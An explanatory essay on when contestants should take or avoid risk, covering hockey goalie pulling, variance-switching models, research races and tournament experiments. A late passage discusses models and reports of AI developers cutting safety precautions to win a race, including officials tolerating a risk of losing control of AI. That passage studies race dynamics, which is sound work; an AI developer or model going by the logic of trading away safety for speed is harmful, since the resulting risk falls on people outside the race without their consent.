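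In other seasons, the trailing team's scoring rate was similar, but the leader's varied. *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey*, by Beaudoin and Swartz, reports that teams with six skaters against five scored every 8.5 minutes in 2007–08, or about 1.97% per ten seconds. They conceded every 2.6 to 3.1 minutes, or roughly 5.9% per ten seconds, which is more often than in Asness and Brown's data. Meghan Hall's analysis of the 2013–14 to 2019–20 seasons, *The State of Goalie Pulling in the NHL* (Hockey Graphs, 2020), gives a scoring rate of about 1.8% per ten seconds. These figures all come from teams that usually pulled their goalie in the last two minutes, so they can't show what would happen with five or six minutes left.

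### How other models reach different times

The earliest model, by Donald Morrison in 1976, compared pulling the goalie now with never pulling. Beaudoin and Swartz explain that this leaves out the option of pulling later, so a pull that is better than never pulling can still be too early. Morrison and Rita Wheat corrected the mistake in 1986 and recommended pulling with about 2:00 to 2:30 left when the teams are equal.

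Erkut (1987), in *More on Morrison and Wheat's "Pulling the Goalie Revisited"*, dropped the assumption of equal teams after his students in Edmonton, whose team was then among the best in hockey, objected to it. In the cases that Asness and Brown compare with their own, he recommended that a team one goal down pull its goalie with about 1:40 to 2:50 left. When they put his scoring rates into their model, they get 1:40 and 3:10, so the recommendations differ mainly because of the data. Teams in Erkut's data averaged nearly four goals a game each, compared with about three in 2015–16, and scored into empty nets especially often.

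Zia Zaman's 2001 model also accounts for the puck's position. According to Asness and Brown, it recommends pulling the goalie at 8:07 when the puck is near the opponent's goal and at 5:09 when it is near the team's own. Zaman and Tan later added the puck's position to Asness and Brown's model in *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account*. They assume that a team cannot concede during the first ten seconds if the puck starts in its attacking zone, and cannot score if it starts in its defensive zone. After those ten seconds, they assume the coach has no information about the puck. They also assume that getting the goalie back takes 60 seconds, because the coach must wait for a stop in play.

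In Zaman and Tan's model, a team one goal down should pull its goalie with 9:10 left if play starts in the attacking zone and with 5:30 left if it starts in the middle of the rink. If play starts in the defensive zone, the coach should wait for the puck to move up the ice unless almost no time is left. The attacking-zone time is sensitive to the model's assumptions, and rises to 15:00 if the goalie can return after 20 seconds. The advice to start an early pull with a face-off near the opponent's goal is more reliable than any exact time.

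Beaudoin and Swartz used every goal and penalty of the 2007–08 season to estimate separate scoring rates for situations such as six skaters against four. They then simulated 150 million whole games for each strategy. An away team one goal down with three minutes left earned an average of 0.253 points if it pulled its goalie at once and kept him out until it tied, compared with 0.205 if it followed the usual practice of waiting until the last minute. A home team two goals down with six minutes left averaged 0.080 points with the best strategy they tried and 0.051 with the usual one.

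Asness and Brown report that Beaudoin and Swartz recommend pulling the goalie with three minutes left, and they attribute the difference from their own 6:10 to penalties. A team that waits may be awarded a power play, which gives it an extra skater while an opponent is in the penalty box, and that can be a better time to pull. But Beaudoin and Swartz tested three minutes as part of a short list of strategies and say that better ones probably exist, so their result does not rule out pulling earlier.

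Their data also include a reason to pull the goalie that Asness and Brown's model omits. In 652 minutes with a goalie out, referees called 84 penalties on the leading team and 44 on the team that had pulled. A trailing team that already has a power play gains even more from another attacker, since it then scores every 5.5 minutes on average and concedes every 4.8. Beaudoin and Swartz used this to judge a notorious decision Patrick Roy made in 2009 as coach of a Quebec junior team. Three goals down with more than 12 minutes left, he pulled his goalie to attack with six skaters against three. The opponent soon scored into the empty net, and his team lost 4–1. In the simulation, based on NHL rates, a plan like his earned 0.081 points per game, compared with 0.066 for the usual practice.

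### What NHL coaches do now

Coaches have moved toward the models' optimal times, but most still pull the goalie with much less than 6:10 left. In 2007–08 they typically did so with about a minute left when one goal down and 1:30 left when two down. According to The Spokesman-Review, Hall found that the average time left when teams pulled the goalie while one goal down rose from 1:13 in 2013–14 to 1:46 in 2019–20, then fell to 1:37 in the 2020–21 season up to 18 March. Yost (2018), in *Data is influencing the strategy behind pulling goaltenders*, put it at about two minutes in the first weeks of 2018–19, and at about three minutes for larger deficits. Hall's later averages suggest that coaches did not keep pulling goalies as early as they had in those weeks.

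Hall's series stops in 2021, and the later evidence on timing comes mostly from coaches. Jared Bednar of the Colorado Avalanche said in 2022 that many coaches felt comfortable pulling the goalie with three minutes left. Kris Knoblauch of the Edmonton Oilers said during the 2023–24 season that teams were doing it with four to six minutes left, depending on the score. He prefers to start play with the extra attacker from a face-off near the opponent's goal, as Zaman and Tan recommend.

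Goals into empty nets are an indirect measure of how early teams pull their goalies. Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL* reports that they made up 2.4% of all goals in 2005–06 and 7.0% in the first quarter of the 2024–25 season. Teams averaged 13.8 of them in 2023–24. Trailing teams have also been scoring more with the extra attacker. *Multigoal comebacks, 6-on-5 scoring on rise this season*, an NHL.com article, reports 61 six-on-five goals in the opening weeks of 2024–25, the most at that stage since tracking began in 2009–10. Longer spells without a goalie would produce both increases, but neither gives an average pull time.

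Coaches wait longer than the simple model recommends partly because of factors it ignores, such as tired players and the position of the puck. They may also worry about how a heavy defeat will look, which Asness and Brown count among the main reasons for waiting.

### Have earlier pulls won more points?

Teams that pulled their goalie when down one goal tied the game 13.5% of the time in 2013–14 and 18.1% in the 2021 data. The rates in Asness and Brown's table predict a smaller rise, from about 12% to 15%, when teams pull with 1:37 left instead of 1:13. Their model is therefore roughly right for the pull times coaches have used.

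The higher success rate exaggerates the benefit, however. When a coach pulls the goalie 24 seconds earlier, any tying goal his team would have scored anyway in that time counts as a successful pull. A team at even strength scores in about 1.6% of 24-second periods, so roughly a third of the 4.6-point rise would have appeared even if the extra attacker had made no difference. Successes are rare when teams trail by more. Hockey Graphs counts 25 in seven seasons for teams two goals down and none for teams three down.

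Urban Affairs' *Is it Time for NHL Coaches to Stop Pulling Their Goalies?* covers 70 Edmonton games from 2022–23 and part of 2023–24 in which either side pulled its goalie. The trailing team tied only four of them. In about 98 minutes without a goalie, teams scored nine goals and conceded 37. The article doesn't estimate how those teams would have done with their goalies in, but at Asness and Brown's even-strength rate, they would have scored about four goals in that time. Even if the Edmonton figures were typical, a team one goal down that cared only about the next goal should still pull its goalie with about 2:30 left.

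A single team's results with its goalie pulled are mostly luck. In 2021–22, Seattle scored five goals and Minnesota scored 18, each in 42 opportunities with an extra attacker. Hall split each team's season into odd and even games and found almost no relation between its scoring rates in the two halves. A team plays only about 34 minutes a season with its goalie out, which is too little time to show whether it is good at playing that way.

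*Does Pulling the Goalie Lead to a Playoff Appearance?*, a University of Oklahoma thesis, is the most direct test of how the timing of pulls affects the standings. Using six seasons of NHL data, it finds no significant relation between the share of a team's pulls that were well timed and either its points or its chance of reaching the playoffs. An effect of the expected size would be hard to detect this way, because it is small compared with luck. Beaudoin and Swartz estimate that pulling with three minutes left instead of one earns an average team about one point a season, and that a more aggressive plan earns 1.5. Luck alone typically shifts an average team's season total by about eight points.

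The thesis also adjusts for how many goals each team scores and concedes. These totals include goals that result from pulling the goalie, so the adjustment may hide part of that strategy's effect.

Beaudoin and Swartz point out that if every team pulled its goalie at better times, none would gain on the others, because each would lose its own leads as often as it erased its opponents'. The total number of points in the standings would still rise, because more games would reach overtime, and those games give the two teams three points in total instead of two.

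## How should risk change as a match or a race unfolds?

A hockey coach whose team is losing must decide every few seconds how much risk to take, and the best choice depends on the score and the time left. In the simplest version of this problem, one contestant can raise or lower the spread of its results at any moment without changing their average, while its opponent's play stays the same.

The contestant's best policy is to choose the largest available variance when behind and the smallest when ahead. Control theorists call this kind of switching between extremes a "bang-bang" policy. McNamara's *Optimal Control of the Diffusion Coefficient of a Simple Diffusion Process* (1983) gives the conditions on the final reward under which such a policy is the best way to control the variance of a randomly moving quantity.

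With a win-or-lose prize, the policy works because a gain of a given size helps a contestant who is behind more than an equal loss hurts, and the reverse holds for one who is ahead. A contestant with a Z of −1 wins 15.9% of the time. A coin flip that raises or lowers Z by 0.5 gives it a chance of either 30.9% or 6.7%, which averages 18.8%. At a Z of +1, the same coin flip reduces its chance of winning from 84.1% to 81.2%.

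When one side is stronger, whether a contestant is behind depends on the expected final margin, not the current one. A weaker contestant that is level halfway through a match can expect to finish behind, so it should already be gambling, as long as gambling doesn't lower its average result.

### What a contestant gains by switching

Let two equal sides start level, and let the standard deviation of the margin over a given time be σ(behind) while the contestant trails and σ(ahead) while it leads. Its chance of finishing ahead is

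σ(behind) / (σ(behind) + σ(ahead))

A contestant that doubles the spread whenever it is behind therefore wins two times in three, against an opponent who is just as good.

Keilson and Wellner (1978) proved the result behind this formula in *Oscillating Brownian Motion*. Brownian motion is what a random walk becomes when its steps are very small and very frequent. In their version, the variance changes each time the motion crosses zero. At any later time, its position follows half of one bell curve above zero and half of a wider or narrower one below. The formula gives the probability that the position is above zero, which is the same as the average share of time the contestant spends in the lead.

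Every gamble here is fair, so the contestant's average final margin is zero whatever the switching rule. Losing margins are on average twice as large as winning ones because the spread is twice as large when the contestant is behind. Wins must therefore be twice as common as losses to keep the average at zero. If σ(ahead) is 10 points and σ(behind) is 20 over the whole match, the contestant wins two-thirds of the time by an average of 8 points and loses one-third of the time by an average of 16.

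Keilson and Wellner also describe a version with separate steps that shows where the extra wins come from. Suppose the margin moves up or down by one point every round when the contestant is behind. When the contestant is ahead or level, cautious play makes the margin move in only a quarter of the rounds, which halves the standard deviation of the change per round. The margin therefore stays about four times as long at each winning value as at the matching losing one. But because it moves more slowly on the winning side, it ranges only half as far from zero there, so overall the contestant spends about twice as much time ahead as behind.

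In a contest between equals, a contestant that could freeze the margin whenever it led would in effect have the right to stop when ahead, and its chance of winning would approach 100%. In practice the opponent's luck also moves the margin, and the contestant can't control that. If the opponent's standard deviation is always 1 and the contestant can choose 1 or 2, the margin's standard deviation is √2 when the contestant leads and √5 when it trails. Its chance of winning is then about 61%, compared with 67% if only its own luck moved the margin.

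The formula extends to a contestant that starts behind. It must first draw level, and from then on the ratio gives its chance. A contestant that always uses the high variance finishes ahead in half of the cases in which it draws level, so its chance of drawing level at some point is twice its chance of winning with that fixed plan. Consider again the underdog with an expected margin of −5 points, which can choose a standard deviation of 10 or 15:

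| | Always 10 | Always 15 | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Underdog (expected margin −5)** | 30.9% | 36.9% | 44.3% |
| **Favorite (expected margin +5)** | 69.1% | 63.1% | 75.3% |

The underdog gains more from being able to switch plans partway through than from choosing the riskier plan at the start. The favorite also gains from being able to switch, because it can start cautiously and gamble later if things go wrong.

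*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* gives the same advice for contests played over several rounds, though an intermediate level of variability is best in some of the cases it covers. When taking a risk lowers the average result, as pulling the goalie does, a contestant that is only slightly behind should wait before taking it.

### When both sides can adjust

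Much of the gain from switching disappears if the opponent can switch too. Suppose both sides are equally good and each can choose a standard deviation of 1 or 2. Whoever is behind chooses 2 and whoever is ahead chooses 1, so the margin's standard deviation is always √5. From a level start, each side wins half the time.

When two sides compete for a fixed prize that only one can win, extra variance never helps both at the same moment. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, study a rivalry with no set end, in which it can help both. At every moment, each player receives a payoff that depends on how far ahead or behind it is, as when two firms' profits depend on the quality gap between their products. The players' choices affect the variance of the gap but not its average movement.

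Anderson and Cabral show that patient players choose safety when they are far enough ahead and risk when they are far enough behind. They also give a condition under which both players choose risk when neither is far ahead. The gap then changes quickly, and one player soon becomes dominant. Both can prefer risk only if their combined payoff varies with the gap. For example, two firms with nearly identical products might compete away most of their profits, so each would accept an even chance of becoming the market leader or a distant second.

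### Liu's race with a way out

Contestants cannot give up in either of these models. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, adds a cost of staying in the race, so a follower must decide both whether to keep competing and how much risk to take.

In Liu's model, two rivals compete for a prize *P*. Each pays a cost *c* per unit of time until it quits, and a rival that quits can't return. At every moment, each chooses between a safe way of working, which moves it forward at a steady rate of 1, and a risky one, which moves it forward at an average rate of 1 + π with standard deviation σ, where π can be negative. Whoever is ahead has a constant chance per unit of time, λ, of finishing the project and taking the whole prize. Both discount future money at rate *r*. The race is worth entering only if the leader's expected prize per unit of time exceeds its cost, so the ratio φ = λ*P*/*c* must be above 1.

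In Liu's race, a follower that stays in always gambles, however poor the gamble. If it played safe, the leader could too, the gap would never change, and the follower would keep paying to stay in a race it couldn't win. Basketball is different because both teams' ordinary shots involve luck, so an underdog that plays its normal game can still win. Skinner's trailing team should therefore sometimes refuse a gamble that Liu's follower would take.

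The follower quits when the gap reaches a threshold, *k*\*. If the gamble has the same average as safe work (π = 0), Liu's equations reduce to

cosh(2ξ*k*\*) = φ cosh(ξ*k*\*), with ξ = √(2(*r* + λ)) / σ

where cosh(*x*) is the hyperbolic cosine, the average of e^*x* and e^−*x*. Suppose a year of safe work is one unit of progress, the leader succeeds at a rate of 0.45 per year, the discount rate is 0.05, and the prize is worth about 4.4 years of costs. Then φ = 2. If σ is also 1, so that a year of gambling has a standard deviation equal to a year of safe progress, then ξ = 1 and *k*\* is about 0.83. The follower gives up when it is ten months behind. At five months behind it stays in, with a 23% chance of winning.

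What the leader does depends on how good the gamble is. Liu divides the possibilities into three cases:

- **Low return (π ≤ 0).** The risky method is no faster on average than the safe one, and only the follower uses it.
- **High return.** The risky method is so much faster that both rivals always use it.
- **Medium return.** The risky method is somewhat faster. The follower always uses it, and the leader uses it only when it is far ahead.

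The boundary between medium and high depends on π/σ and rises with φ. With the numbers above, it is at π = 0.24. The next table shows the model's solutions for five gambles.

| Average progress per year of gambling | Follower quits when behind by | Leader gambles |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 8 months | never |
| **0.5** | 9 months | never |
| **1** | 10 months | never |
| **1.12** | 12 months | when more than 6 months ahead |
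| **1.25** | 14 months | always |

In the first row, even a follower only a few months behind would abandon safe work for a method that makes no progress on average, because the method offers a chance of a jump large enough to take the lead.

The leader in the 1.12 row gambles only because the risky method is faster on average. This seems to break the rule that leaders should play safe, but Liu proves that the leader dislikes variance whenever the follower is still competing. When the leader is slightly ahead, the danger of losing the lead outweighs the extra speed. When it is far ahead, a bad result is unlikely to let the follower catch up, and a good one widens the gap until the follower quits, guaranteeing the leader the win. Liu calls this the preemptive motive.

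The follower stays in the race longer when the prize is more valuable. When π = 0, doubling the prize raises the quitting point from 10 months to 17. Halving σ instead lowers it to five months, and as σ approaches zero the follower quits as soon as it falls behind. This limit matches a result by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983). They found that a firm with even a tiny head start can drive out its rivals if they have no way to overtake it, but that a rival with some chance of pulling ahead competes vigorously. The quitting point first rises with λ and then falls, because a higher rate of success makes the race more profitable but gives the follower less time to catch up.

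Liu also asks how a sponsor that wants a project finished soon should divide a fixed budget between winner and loser. In this version the follower can also succeed, though at a lower rate than the leader, so the sponsor wants to keep both rivals working. The winner should get all of a small budget, but a larger one should be split almost equally, with slightly more for the winner, to keep both in the race until one succeeds. If the leader succeeds at a rate of 0.3 per year, the follower at 0.1, and staying in costs 1 per year, the sponsor should switch to the nearly equal split when the budget reaches 5.

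All of these results describe an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither rival can gain by changing strategy alone. Liu proves that each equilibrium is unique within a broad class but leaves open whether others exist outside it.

### Why a follower chooses a less promising line of research

*R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) applies the same logic to industrial research. It gives conditions under which the leader in an endless race picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. Cabral presents this as a formal version of the sporting idea that a side that is behind has nothing to lose. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* reaches a similar conclusion for two firms and two stages of innovation. In that model, the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that need the same effort on average.

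A follower can increase the variance of the gap without using a riskier technology, by doing something different from the leader. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, two firms with fixed research budgets each choose one of two research paths in each period. Cabral's example is two laboratories looking for a better superconductor, each deciding which type of ceramic to test. Whether a ceramic works depends on the material, not the laboratory, so two labs that test the same one succeed or fail together. Their risks are perfectly correlated, so the gap between them can't change.

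Suppose the better path succeeds in 50% of periods and the other in 45%. If both firms take the better path, the gap between them stays the same. If the follower takes the worse path while the leader takes the better one, the follower gains a step on the leader 22.5% of the time and loses one 27.5% of the time. It falls further behind by an average of 0.05 steps per period, but it now has a chance to catch up.

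The leader wants to copy the follower, and the follower wants to avoid being copied, so neither wants to be predictable. If the two paths are equally good, each firm chooses at random with equal probability. If one is slightly better, the leader takes it more than half the time and the follower less than half. The gap between the firms therefore tends to grow, even though both spend the same amount and the follower chooses as well as it can.

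Cabral sets out several limits to his result. If one path is much better than the other, both firms take it. His main proof covers only leaders who are far ahead, and versions that apply at every gap need extra assumptions about how patient the firms are. He also suspects that research races with more than two firms are more complicated, as sailing races are. In a race between two boats, the leader's best tactic is to cover the other boat, matching its moves so that both get much the same wind, but a leader can't cover several boats at once.

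### Races in which a failed gamble harms everyone

In all these contests, a failed gamble hurts the contestant that took it and helps its opponent. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford, 2013) models a race in which the winner's gamble can ruin every competitor. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by neglecting safety.

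Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions builds the AI, which is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for all the teams. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

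Start with the case in which teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same *s*. If one of the *n* teams cuts its precautions by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, however many rivals it has. Each time the cut turns a rival's win into its own, it gains *se* on average. The cost is that its AI is less safe, which matters only if it wins, and it does so with probability 1/*n*. Gain and cost balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so

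*s* = μ / (*ne*)

or 1 if this is larger. More teams mean fewer precautions, because each team's own care is less likely to matter. More enmity has the same effect. So does a small μ, which means that teams differ little in skill and that cutting corners counts for more.

Information changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability *c*, the equilibrium level of precautions is *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*), as long as this is at most 1. If all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. The leading team can afford precautions equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to the maximum of 1. If it took more, the second team would do better by cutting its own precautions enough to win. The following figures are the average risk of disaster when *e* = 1 and μ = 2:

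| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **3 teams** | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| **4 teams** | 50% | 60% | 61% |

Armstrong and colleagues find it surprising that public information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses precautions suited to an average race. Once capabilities are public, a team with a narrow lead knows it can take almost no precautions without losing that lead. The figures depend on the chosen values of *e* and μ, and with less enmity public information can be safer than private information. The figures are useful for comparing kinds of race, but they don't estimate the danger of any real race.

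A losing hockey team has little left to lose when it pulls its goalie, but an AI developer that is about to lose the race still has something to protect unless *e* is 1. Suppose its rival will win with an AI that is 90% likely to be safe, and the developer could win instead by cutting precautions until its own AI is only 30% likely to be safe. Its expected value is 0.3 if it does this and 0.9 × (1 − *e*) if it doesn't, so it should cut precautions only if *e* is above two-thirds. People outside the race who don't mind which team wins would always prefer the 90% chance, and the developer's gamble would put them at risk without their consent.

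Governments could reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials in a future race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable. It adds that a race would probably leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the competitors, presumably the United States and China, to cooperate on it.

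At least one AI developer has made its caution depend on its position in the race. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that a new version of the company's safety policy had dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new rule resembles the model with public capabilities, in which the leading team takes more precautions as its lead grows. If several developers adopted this rule and none had a significant lead, none would have to pause, even if all lacked adequate safeguards.

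*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster but added to a risk. The researchers varied the maximum risk across three groups and asked whether choices followed the level of risk, the participant's own taste for risk or the state of the race. According to the title, falling behind drives the unsafe choices, as Liu's and Cabral's models would predict. But participants who chose unsafe development endangered only their own result. The experiment is therefore closer to a hockey team pulling its goalie than to the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, and it does not show whether people who are behind would hold back if failure also harmed everyone else.

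## When should a favorite gamble or an underdog play safe?

A favorite can gain by gambling, or an underdog by playing safe, when risk changes how hard both sides work, when their luck is correlated, or when many rivals compete for one prize.

### When risk changes how hard people work

In 1981 the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen published a model of jobs in which pay depends on rank. Two workers compete for a promotion, and whoever produces more gets the higher wage, however small the difference. Output depends on both effort and luck. Extra effort is a burden, and it benefits a worker only if it turns a loss into a win, so its value depends on how likely a very close result is.

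Kräkel and Sliwka add ability to this model. Let *a* be the gap in ability and σ the standard deviation of the margin. If both sides work equally hard, one more unit of effort raises either side's chance of winning by the density of luck at the ability gap, which for normal luck is

*g* = e^(−*a*²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

The density *g* is highest when σ equals the ability gap. For a gap of 5 points, *g* is 0.022 when σ is 2.5, 0.048 when σ is 5 and 0.035 when σ is 10. With very little luck, the favorite nearly always wins, so extra effort rarely matters. Close results are also rare when there is a lot of luck, because the margin is usually large in one direction or the other.

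Kräkel and Sliwka assume that the cost of effort rises with its square. Each side then chooses an effort of *Wg*/*c*, where *W* is the difference between the winner's and the loser's pay and *c* sets how costly effort is. The return to effort is the same for both, so they work equally hard, neither gains an advantage, and both would be better off if both worked less. A change in risk therefore has a likelihood effect, which helps one side and hurts the other, and an effort effect, which helps or hurts both.

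Risk's effect on effort is easiest to see between equally able contestants. Risk doesn't change either side's 50% chance of winning, but more luck always makes effort less worthwhile. In a 2002 article, Hans Hvide showed that two equal contestants both choose as much risk as they can and then work very little, as if they had silently agreed to do so at the expense of whoever is paying for the contest.

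A favorite with a small advantage can reason in the same way. Suppose it is 2 points better, each side can choose a standard deviation of 5 or 10, and an effort that adds *e* points to output costs *e*²/300 of the prize. Then:

| | Favorite wins | Effort by each side | Cost of effort, as share of prize | Favorite's expected gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose 5** | 61% | 8.1 points | 22% | 39% of prize |
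| **One chooses 5, the other 10** | 57% | 5.3 points | 9% | 48% of prize |
| **Both choose 10** | 56% | 4.2 points | 6% | 50% of prize |

Whichever standard deviation the underdog chooses, the favorite does better choosing 10. Its chance of winning falls a little, but the effort it saves is worth more. Kräkel and Sliwka show that a favorite gambles this way when the ability gap is small and the prize is large compared with the cost of effort. A hockey team or a chess engine has little reason to gamble to save effort, because it will play at full strength anyway.

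When the ability gap is large compared with the luck involved, extra luck raises effort, because it gives the underdog a real chance and forces the favorite to respond. Both sides can then save effort by keeping luck low, which reinforces the favorite's usual preference for caution. Kräkel and Sliwka conclude that the underdog will play safe too if the prize is large enough. Kräkel (2007), in *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players*, reaches a similar conclusion for contestants who value the prize differently.

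But it is hard to find numbers for which a cautious underdog makes sense. Take an underdog that is 8 points weaker when σ is 5. With equal effort it wins 5.5% of the time. For a small cut in risk to benefit it, effort must already be costing it at least 5.7% of the prize. It would then do better not to try at all. The same conflict arises for any ability gap. The underdog gains from slightly less luck only if

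(*W*/*c*) × *ga*/σ² > *a*²/(*a*² − σ²)

and the right-hand side is always greater than 1 when *a* exceeds σ. Yet the underdog's effort is its best choice only if the left-hand side is at most 1. Kräkel's example with normal luck runs into the same problem. The effort effect is therefore a better reason for favorites to gamble than for underdogs to play safe.

### Laboratory tests of the effort and likelihood effects

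A favorite can raise its chance of winning by gambling if the gamble makes its opponent give up. This can happen when effort comes in large steps, as when a politician must decide whether to raise money for a full campaign. Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck tested this discouragement effect together with the other two in *Risk taking and investing in electoral competition*.

The experiment involved 720 students in Cologne, divided among six treatments. In each round, two students competed for 100 talers, worth 10 euros. One of them first chose whether luck in the contest would be drawn uniformly from −2 to 2 or from −4 to 4. Both saw the choice, and each then decided whether to pay for one extra point. If only one student paid, that student won 75% of the time under low risk and 62.5% under high risk. The extra point therefore raised a student's expected winnings by 25 talers under low risk and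 12.5 under high risk, whatever the other student did.

Each of the three cost settings isolates one effect. The favorite chose the risk in three treatments and the underdog in the other three. The expected payoffs below assume that both sides then choose effort optimally.

| | Cost of effort (favorite, underdog) | Favorite's payoff (low risk, high risk) | Underdog's payoff (low risk, high risk) | Favorites choosing high risk | Underdogs choosing high risk |
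|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood** | 8, 60 | 67, 54.5 | 25, 37.5 | 32% | 73% |
| **Effort** | 22, 24 | 28, 50 | 26, 50 | 52% | 49% |
| **Discouragement** | 8, 24 | 42, 54.5 | 26, 37.5 | 33% | 59% |

Students mostly followed the theory in the likelihood treatments, where risk doesn't affect effort and the Z rule holds. In the effort treatments, high risk would have let both sides stop paying for effort that cancelled out, but only about half the students chose it. Most who chose low risk then paid for the extra point, while most who chose high risk didn't. Kräkel and colleagues think the first group wanted to keep control of the result. Keeping control cost them more than 20 talers on average if the opponent also chose its best effort.

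The favorites' caution in the discouragement treatment is easier to justify. Under low risk, an underdog gained only one taler on average by paying 24 for an extra point, and about half of them didn't pay. If the underdog doesn't pay, the favorite gets 67 talers under low risk and 54.5 under high risk. Low risk is therefore the better choice if the favorite expects more than half of underdogs not to pay. Among favorites who chose low risk, 53% expected their opponent not to pay. Their choice was reasonable given how underdogs behaved, so the result doesn't show that people fail to see the discouragement effect.

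*Risk Taking in Winner-Take-All Competition* (Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck, 2008) reports an earlier version of the experiment, which tested only favorites and involved 180 students. It also found that the likelihood effect was robust and the other two effects were not. In both versions, only one side chose the risk and each student had ten practice rounds, so the conditions were simpler than in most real contests.

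### Underdogs who think they are favorites

A contestant's choice of risk depends on the ability gap it believes exists. Jacober and Santos-Pinto study two equal contestants who each overestimate their own ability by the same amount and know that the other does too. Each therefore thinks it is the favorite and that risk threatens its advantage. If the overestimate is small, both still choose high risk to save effort, as in Hvide's result, but if it is large enough, both play safe.

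In their numerical example, each side chooses a standard deviation of 2 or 4. Contestants who judge themselves accurately or overestimate themselves only slightly choose 4. Once the overestimate reaches about one point, both sides choose 2. Effort affects the outcome more when risk is lower, so these contestants also work harder than accurate ones. By their formula, contestants who overestimate themselves by 2 points choose an effort of 1.19, compared with 0.75 for accurate ones. If they overestimate themselves by more than about 3.3 points, they feel so far ahead that they work less than accurate contestants.

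Jacober and Santos-Pinto find that both sides can also choose low risk when their abilities differ. The weaker side plays safe because it wrongly thinks it is ahead. With effort held fixed, this mistake lowers its chance of winning. One overconfident contestant can also make an opponent with accurate beliefs more cautious. If the overconfident contestant works much less, the opponent becomes the real favorite and has a lead to protect. Jacober and Santos-Pinto don't test these theoretical results on people.

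### When both sides face the same luck

Two fund managers who own the same shares will do well or badly together, so a rise in the market won't change which of them is ahead. If ρ is the correlation between two sides' results, the variance of the margin is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

A correlation of 0 gives the sum used in the Z rule. With a correlation of 1, the two sides' luck moves together exactly, so it cancels out if their standard deviations are equal.

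Suppose the underdog is 5 points worse on average and both sides have a standard deviation of 10. If their results are independent, the underdog wins 36.2% of the time. If the correlation between them is 0.9, it wins only 13.2%, although each side's own results vary as much as before. The underdog should therefore look for risks that its opponent isn't taking. With the 0.9 correlation, it would gain by switching to an independent strategy with the same standard deviation even if this lowered its average by 10 points.

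This can reverse the usual advice about who should gamble. Let each side choose between a safe option with a fixed score and a risky option with a standard deviation of 10 and the same average. If both take the risky option, the correlation between their results is 0.9. The favorite, which is still 5 points better on average, then wins with these probabilities:

| | Underdog plays safe | Underdog gambles |
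|---|---|---|
| **Favorite plays safe** | 100% | 69% |
| **Favorite gambles** | 69% | 87% |

If the underdog gambles, the favorite should gamble too, because most of the luck then cancels out. But if the favorite gambles, the underdog should play safe, because it then wins whenever the favorite's gamble goes badly. Each side therefore has to choose at random, as in Cabral's model of research races. In equilibrium, each gambles 64% of the time, and the favorite wins about 80% of contests. If the risks were independent, the favorite would always play safe, the underdog would always gamble, and the favorite would win 69%. When both gambles have the same standard deviation, copying the underdog's gamble helps the favorite if the correlation between them is above one half.

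In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) analyzed a two-person contest of this kind, allowing for any correlation between the risky options. They found that the best choices depend strongly on the correlation and on the size of any lead. When they ran the contest in a laboratory, participants mostly behaved as the theory predicted, so people seem able to take correlation into account when it is part of a simple, clearly described game.

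In the 1983 America's Cup, the American yacht *Liberty*, skippered by Dennis Conner, led *Australia II* by three races to one and needed one more win. *Liberty* was ahead early in the fifth race when *Australia II* sailed to the other side of the course, hoping for better wind. Conner didn't follow. The wind shifted in the Australians' favor, and they won that race and the next two to take the Cup. Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff use the race in their book *Thinking Strategically* to explain why leaders should imitate followers. The wind might just as easily have shifted the other way, so the result alone doesn't prove Conner wrong, but following would have made the shift matter much less.

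### Many rivals for one prize

If luck is normally distributed, a contestant gains nothing from extra variance against one opponent of equal ability. It does gain against two, because it has to beat the better of them and so is on average behind the score it needs. When three equal contestants compete for one prize, each wins a third of the time. If one of them doubles its standard deviation, its chance of winning rises to 39.8%, while halving the standard deviation lowers that chance to 28.2%.

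When prizes are scarce, even a better-than-average contestant usually expects to score below what is needed to win. Suppose a large field averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the top 5% win prizes. The score needed is then about 116. A contestant who averages 105 with the same standard deviation wins a prize 12.6% of the time. With a standard deviation of 15, the contestant would win 22.3% of the time, and with 5, only 1.1%. If the top 80% won prizes instead, the score needed would be about 92, and the same contestant would do best with the smallest standard deviation. In *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, the switch from risk to caution comes when half the entrants win, but the exact point depends on the contestant's ability.

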